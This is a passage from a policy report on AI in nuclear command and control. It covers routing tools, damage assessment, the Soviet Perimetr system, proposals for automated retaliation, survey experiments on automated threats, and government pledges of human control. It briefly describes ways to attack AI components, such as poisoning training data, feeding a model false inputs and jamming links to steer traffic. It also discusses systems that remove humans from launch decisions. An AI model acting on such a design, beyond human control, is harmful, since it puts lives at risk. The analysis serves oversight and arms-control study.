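| One program for three links, two links isolated from it | 0.5% |
| One program for all five, with manual operation whenever it fails | 0.04% |

Diverse software and isolated links each cut the risk about tenfold, but in this example either one still leaves it higher than it was without the software. The figure for diverse software is also optimistic, because it assumes that the two programs never fail for the same reason, such as errors in the same training data. Manual operation does best by a wide margin, because the network keeps working when the software fails and loses only the improvement the software provided. But the 0.04% figure assumes that crews always switch to manual operation in time, and they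 would have to do so about 96% of the time just to match the original network.

### After the attack

Whether crews could do that depends on what survives the attack, because an AI routing tool needs power, computing and fresh data. Power and computing are manageable if designers plan for them. An aircraft has its own generators and can carry a small model on board. Crews may lose access to a program that runs in a distant data center as soon as the first cable is cut.

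An AI routing tool needs current reports on the state of the network, but an attack cuts off those reports. A station that has gone silent may have been destroyed or only jammed, and a submarine is often silent on purpose. If the reports are ten minutes old, the tool may send an order through a relay that no longer exists. If the tool's model was trained on peacetime traffic and exercises, its training data also included no examples of a network in this condition.

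A cautious design would limit how old the data may be. Past that limit, the system would switch to a simple method, such as sending every message by every route on a fixed schedule. Crews would need stored frequencies and codes that they could reach without the network. Hays calls for "graceful degradation", in which the failure of one component does not bring down the rest.

Crews would also need practice working without the routing tool. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that people who rely on automation lose their skills and may panic if the AI fails. Commanders would have to switch the tool off regularly in exercises and accept worse performance while it was off.

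### Who gets left off the line

An AI tool can also do harm while it is working correctly. Hays's list of medium risks of AI in NC3 includes automatic changes to communications routes that "inadvertently bypass or exclude key decision-makers". He calls the result a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority.

Suppose the president is aboard an aircraft with a weak, heavily jammed link, while generals in two bunkers have good ones. A program designed for fast and reliable delivery would send warning data to the bunkers first and give the president's link whatever capacity was left. The generals would confer with better information than the president had, and he might hear a summary of their discussion several minutes later. He would still have the legal authority to decide, but others would have shaped the decision before he joined.

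Designers could require the program to keep the president connected and sound an alarm if he drops off. But if the president is dead, a rule that holds everything until his link returns could block a lawful successor's order. This is another case of the conflict between positive and negative control. It is probably safest for the software to choose the path and for people to decide whom it must reach. A medium rating for this risk also seems low during the half hour in which a president may have to decide.

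### AI in attack and defense

AI could make the network harder to hack. Software can monitor far more traffic than analysts can, spot an intruder's unusual behavior and cut off an infected terminal within seconds. It can also search the network's code for flaws before an enemy finds them. These defenses matter more as digital equipment replaces analog systems.

But every AI component also adds code and data that an attacker can target. An attacker can corrupt the training data or, as Horowitz and colleagues describe, feed a trained model false inputs that fool it. An enemy who understands how a routing tool picks routes could also jam the good ones to steer traffic onto a link that he controls or can listen to. Encryption would stop him from reading or forging an order, but he could still delay it. Sending important messages by several routes at once would make this attack less effective.

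Attackers also have AI, and the Federation of American Scientists workshop report predicts that it will make hacking more efficient for both states and groups without state backing. That would weaken any assumption that only a few states could assemble enough skilled attackers.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI may depend on how quickly each can act. An attacker can use a new model the day he gets it, but a defender who finds a flaw in a certified nuclear system has to fix it without breaking anything else and then show that the repair is safe. Congress requires an assessment of NC3's resilience to cyberattack only once a year. Workshop participants suggested air gaps (physical separation from other networks) to stop an AI agent from spreading between systems. Air gaps also block quick updates and some of the fresh data that a routing tool needs, so they suit backup links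 better than the main network.

### Attacks on shared systems

When nuclear and conventional forces share networks, an attack aimed at conventional forces could be mistaken for an attack on nuclear command and control, and better cyber defense cannot remove this danger. The AEHF satellites are certified for nuclear orders, but Hays notes that in practice they mostly carry conventional traffic. In a conventional war, an enemy might jam or destroy one to cut off troops in the field, and officials in Washington could see this as the first step of a decapitation attack. US defense officials have said that an attack on NC3 would be highly escalatory, according to the Congressional Research Service. CJADC2 and commercial links would increase the number of systems where an ordinary military attack could be misread this way.

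Defenders of sharing satellites between nuclear and other users argue that more users can justify more satellites, and that an enemy may avoid attacking a shared satellite for fear of a nuclear response. But this fear deters an enemy only if it knows the satellite carries nuclear communications. Otherwise, it may attack them without realizing it.

Automatic rerouting that restores the president's links within seconds gives him less reason to fear that he is about to lose control of his forces. But a tool trained to look for attacks might label a technical fault as jamming, and officers already expecting a strike would be inclined to believe it. As with missile warnings, access to the raw readings would help them question it. Using separate satellites for nuclear communications would make an enemy's intentions clearer if he attacked them, because he would have no conventional reason to do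 so. They would also cost more, and he would know exactly which satellites to hit first if he decided on a nuclear strike.

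## Command after a strike, from damage assessment to automated retaliation

After the first weapons land, whoever is in command has to find out whether the president is alive and, if not, whether anyone can reach the lawful successor. They also need to know which submarines, bombers and missiles can still fire, which communication links still work in both directions, and what the enemy has hit and spared.

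Planners need a damage assessment before they can revise the war plan. The prewar plan may assign a target to a bomber that was destroyed on its runway, or aim three warheads at an airfield that has already been destroyed. Leaders who want to limit the war also need to know what the enemy chose not to strike. If the enemy struck only military bases, they may want to spare its cities and hold some forces in reserve, so that it still has something to lose.

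Nuclear command also includes ending the war. The Pentagon's description of NC3, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, covers the "termination" of nuclear operations as well as the use of the weapons. An order to stop can be harder to deliver than an order to launch because it has to reach every surviving crew. If 20 submarine crews survive and each has a 95% chance of receiving a given message, a launch order would reach 19 of them on average, which is enough to retaliate. The chance that a ceasefire order reaches all 20 is only about 36%, and one crew that misses it could restart the war. Commanders can repeat the message, but only while they still have a working transmitter.

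### Damage assessment with most of the data missing

The American warning system already takes in data from sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Software could use the position and size of each explosion, along with a map of bases, to estimate the damage, the fallout and the effect on radio links. Image-recognition programs could search satellite pictures for craters and intact aircraft, and language models could extract facts from hundreds of garbled reports. Computers are much faster than staff officers at matching surviving weapons to remaining targets within limits of range, fuel and timing.

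It is not publicly known how much of this US Strategic Command does. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball. The statement refers to interpreting large streams of data, which could mean almost anything from intelligence to maintenance records.

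Kimball warns that speed could weaken human oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as the decision itself. This worry probably applies most to replanning after a strike. Officers who have worked on a peacetime war plan for months can explain why each target is in it. If software writes a new plan in ten minutes, a president may approve it before anyone notices that one target is the headquarters of the only enemy general able to order a ceasefire.

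Missing data is a harder problem than speed. For example, a base that had a 50% chance of surviving an attack might not answer a call afterward. If working bases answer 99% of calls in peacetime, a model trained on peacetime traffic would estimate about a 99% chance that this base was destroyed. But after a nuclear attack, a surviving base might get a message out only 40% of the time, in which case its silence raises the chance of destruction from 50% to only about 63%. The model would count surviving forces as destroyed, and leaders who believe they have lost most of their arsenal may hurry to use the rest.

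The data will also be scarcest where the damage is worst, because explosions destroy the sensors near them. The enemy can falsify some of the data that remains. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentine troops heaped earth on the runway at Port Stanley so that it looked cratered from the air. Encryption cannot show whether a crater in a photograph is real, and it does not stop an enemy from jamming a surviving base so that it appears destroyed. A useful tool would keep "destroyed", "silent" and "confirmed alive" as separate categories and give commanders a range for what survives rather than a single count.

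### Who can order retaliation if the leaders are dead

All of this assumes that someone with authority is alive to read the assessment. Governments have prepared for the other case in several ways.

The United States relies first on succession. The legal order runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and the airborne command posts give a successor somewhere to command from. But it is difficult to establish who is alive. If the vice president is out of contact, an official further down the list may take over in good faith while the vice president is giving orders elsewhere. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress withheld some Air Force money until the service explained how it planned to acquire a replacement airborne command post, according to the Congressional Research Service.

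A president can also delegate authority to commanders before a war. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances. Delegation reduces what an attacker gains by killing the president, but a general who has lost radio contact must judge whether the conditions for using his authority have been met.

Britain uses letters of last resort to prepare for the loss of its government. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand, one for each of the four missile submarines, and the captain opens his only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government. The contents are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the captain and placing the submarine under an ally's command. The letter works even if no transmitter survives. But the captain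 has to judge from underwater, mostly by listening, whether his government is gone, and the instructions may be years old and poorly suited to the actual war.

Automation replaces some or all of these people with sensors and software.

| Method | Main risk to positive control | Main risk to negative control |
|---|---|---|
| Succession and airborne command posts | No successor reaches a working command post in time | Two people each believe they hold the office |
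| Authority delegated in advance | The attack also kills or isolates the delegates | A commander acts on a false alarm or a broken link |
| Letters of last resort | The submarine is lost, or the captain keeps waiting for news | The captain wrongly concludes that the government is gone |
| Automated launch | Sensors or software fail and no order goes out | Bad data, a fault or an intruder causes a launch that nobody stops |

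### Perimetr

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimetr, better known as Dead Hand. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account it worked in four steps:

1. Someone turned the system on.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors found one, the system checked whether it still had an active communications link to the leadership.
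4. If the link was dead, it treated the leaders as dead too and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

According to other accounts, the bunker crew could then fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving forces.

Each step could go wrong. Leaders might misjudge the danger and turn the system on. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selective data that fitted what they already believed about American aggression, and its bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

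The explosion test is fairly strong if it requires signals from all three kinds of sensor: radiation, pressure and seismic. A reactor accident releases radiation without a nuclear blast, while the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013 produced a pressure wave and a seismic signal but no nuclear radiation. However, the sensors could not identify who had set off a nuclear explosion or why, so an accidental nuclear detonation of a Soviet warhead would also have passed the test.

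The communications test is weaker because a cut cable, a power failure or a conventional attack can silence a line while the leaders at the other end are alive. The two tests are partly dependent, since one nuclear blast can set off the sensors and knock out the link through EMP. They could also miss the loss of the leadership. A non-nuclear strike that killed every leader would never have met the explosion test, and a line that still worked with nobody at the other end might have kept the system waiting.

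The last safeguard was the crew of the bunker, which was meant to operate after Moscow had been destroyed. They could refuse, but they would have had little information beyond what the system gave them.

Much about Perimetr remains disputed, including how much freedom the crew had, how seriously Soviet designers considered removing them, and what the system does today. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty. Perimetr is a better precedent for automatically delegating launch authority than for automating the launch itself. Schwartz and Horowitz cite it as a precedent for automated launch, but in their own description a person in the bunker receives the authority to launch.

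Perimetr may also have made a hasty launch less likely, as any survivable command system does. With it switched on, a leader who received an uncertain warning could wait for proof, because retaliation would not depend on his survival. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, made this case for it. The argument holds only if leaders trust the system and enough weapons would survive an attack that arrived while they waited.

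The Soviet Union kept Perimetr secret during the Cold War. The system could still calm Soviet leaders, but it could not deter the Americans, who did not know about it.

### The 2019 proposal for an American system

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarize the case, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones are cutting the time available to respond, so an enemy might hope to cripple the command system before the president could act. "An automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" would remove that hope by making retaliation certain.

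Critics of nuclear automation reply first that such systems fail. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, even though engineers can test an airliner far more realistically than a retaliation system. Failures can also happen too quickly for people to stop them. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, and although the market recovered, a city destroyed in a mistaken nuclear strike would not.

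Another objection to automated retaliation is that it could be hacked. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran war games with military officers, officials and academics, and gave some groups a way to break into the opponent's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario 11% to 21% of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI could improve warning and arms control, insist that accountable humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

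Another weakness is that the proposal automates only the decision, while an attack on the command system also destroys the communication links that carry orders. Without those links, a computer's order is no more likely to arrive than a president's. Automation helps only if the links still work and nobody with authority can act in time, because otherwise a successor or an airborne commander could use them to send the order.

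That case hardly matters for submarines at sea, because they can retaliate hours or days later. It matters more for missiles in silos, which have to be launched before the enemy's warheads arrive. But to save them, a computer would have to launch them on warning data alone, giving up Perimetr's best safeguard, which was to wait for a nuclear explosion.

### Which states have most reason to automate

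Horowitz and colleagues argue that the more a state fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more attractive it will find automation. A government that expects an attack to kill its leaders and destroy most of its launchers may accept some risk of an accidental launch in return for a better chance of retaliating. The United States is not the most likely country to accept this risk, because it has a large submarine force.

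A regime that fears a coup might also automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them without relying on the officer corps.

Boulanin and colleagues also saw fear for a deterrent's survival as a possible driver of automation. If one country announces that AI will let it find mobile missile launchers, its rival may fear for its own launchers and automate in response, even if the tracking software works poorly. American work on finding Russian, Chinese or North Korean launchers could therefore encourage the kind of system that Washington says it will never build.

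Automation is most tempting for states with small arsenals, but these states also tend to have fewer independent sensors and less money for testing, so their automated systems would probably be the least reliable. India and Pakistan face some of this pressure to automate because missiles could fly between them in minutes. There is no good public evidence that either has automated launch.

### Do automated threats frighten people more?

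A state might also automate nuclear launch to intimidate a rival. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, only the other can prevent a crash by swerving. A computer that launches weapons without human approval might have the same effect, since it will carry out a threat that a human leader would abandon as suicidal.

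Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. All participants first read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read one of two versions of a scenario in which he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign of such an attack. Humans kept control of the launch in the non-automated version, while in the automated version an AI system would launch when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed the order.

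The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the same threat under human control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | higher | no significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | lower | no significant difference | lower by 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
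| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

In the first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz explicitly told participants that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the second experiment to make the test harder, and the effect on support for defying Russia was no longer statistically significant. In the third, each member of Parliament read both versions of the threat in random order. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that they would find it easier to justify backing down, but the experiment did not test either explanation.

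Among the politicians, making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. Compared with Putin's vague warning, an explicit threat under human control reduced support for defiance by 0.39 points on the same scale, and automation reduced it by only a further 0.18. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because they made people in the public samples more hostile to nuclear disarmament and more willing to raise military spending.

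The experiments probably overstate what a real government could gain. Respondents were told that the system was on, whereas a real rival would have to prove that it had given up control and had no hidden override. The scenario also involved nuclear launch in response to a conventional attack, a very different threat from retaliation after a nuclear one. The results are a reason to worry about coercion but provide little support for a Dead Hand as a deterrent.

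### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep humans in control, but the promises cover different parts of the system.

| Commitment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
| Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal 2025 | Nuclear safeguards, the validation of orders, and human action in carrying out a president's decision |
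| France and Britain | All actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems as a whole |

The US–China statement is the narrowest of these texts. A system in which AI assessed the attack, chose the options and routed the order would comply with it as long as a president made the decision. The American, French and British wording also covers damage assessment and replanning before the decision, and checking and sending the order after it. But neither these texts nor General Cotton's promise to the Senate specifies how much work the human must do.

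Section 1638 is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise" the safeguards and the requirement for human action. The Congressional Research Service's January 2026 account, which also covers the fiscal 2026 defense act, lists no newer law on this.

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's legally non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that autonomously start a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

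No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The American, British and French governments objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for command systems; it mentions benefits only for disarmament. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan argued that the text ignored risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose about them.

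These votes show that the governments are reluctant to let other countries define a promise to keep machines from launching weapons. They do not show that the governments want machines to launch weapons, since several have promised the opposite. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that, on a separate resolution about military AI, the American delegation warned against "a global governance regime" for the technology.

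The Assembly put the nuclear question on the agenda for its 2026 session. In early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for keeping these weapons under human control, at a conference the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

### Checking the promises

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Within one country, the most practical tool is a fail-safe review, in which independent experts look for ways that an accident, a misunderstanding or an intruder could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. In the defense act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered such a review of American nuclear weapons, command systems and warning systems.

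In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed state conduct new reviews that take AI into account. She argues that older reviews could assume that equipment behaves largely as designed and that engineers can test it adequately, but that these assumptions may not hold for AI. She also doubts that a human in the loop is enough if that person relies on an AI-produced assessment, or if AI has shortened the time for a decision so much that people need AI to keep up.

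A useful review would start by listing every AI tool that informs a nuclear decision, including intelligence software outside the command system. Reviewers could then plant false data in exercises and count how often crews caught it. They could also measure how long officers spent on an assessment before approving it, and switch the tools off to see whether crews could do their jobs without them. These tests would make "human in the loop" measurable, though a crew that knows it is in an exercise may be more alert than one on an ordinary night shift.

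Checking another country's promise that a person will send any launch order is much harder. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a program sends the order. No government is likely to let a rival inspect its launch software, because the inspection could reveal how to disable it. Even if one did, an update could change the software the next day.

States could still voluntarily exchange descriptions of their procedures, as the UN resolution suggests, or show each other that a launch requires physical action by two people. That would be useful evidence about the last step in a launch, but not about how much of the information behind the order came from a machine.
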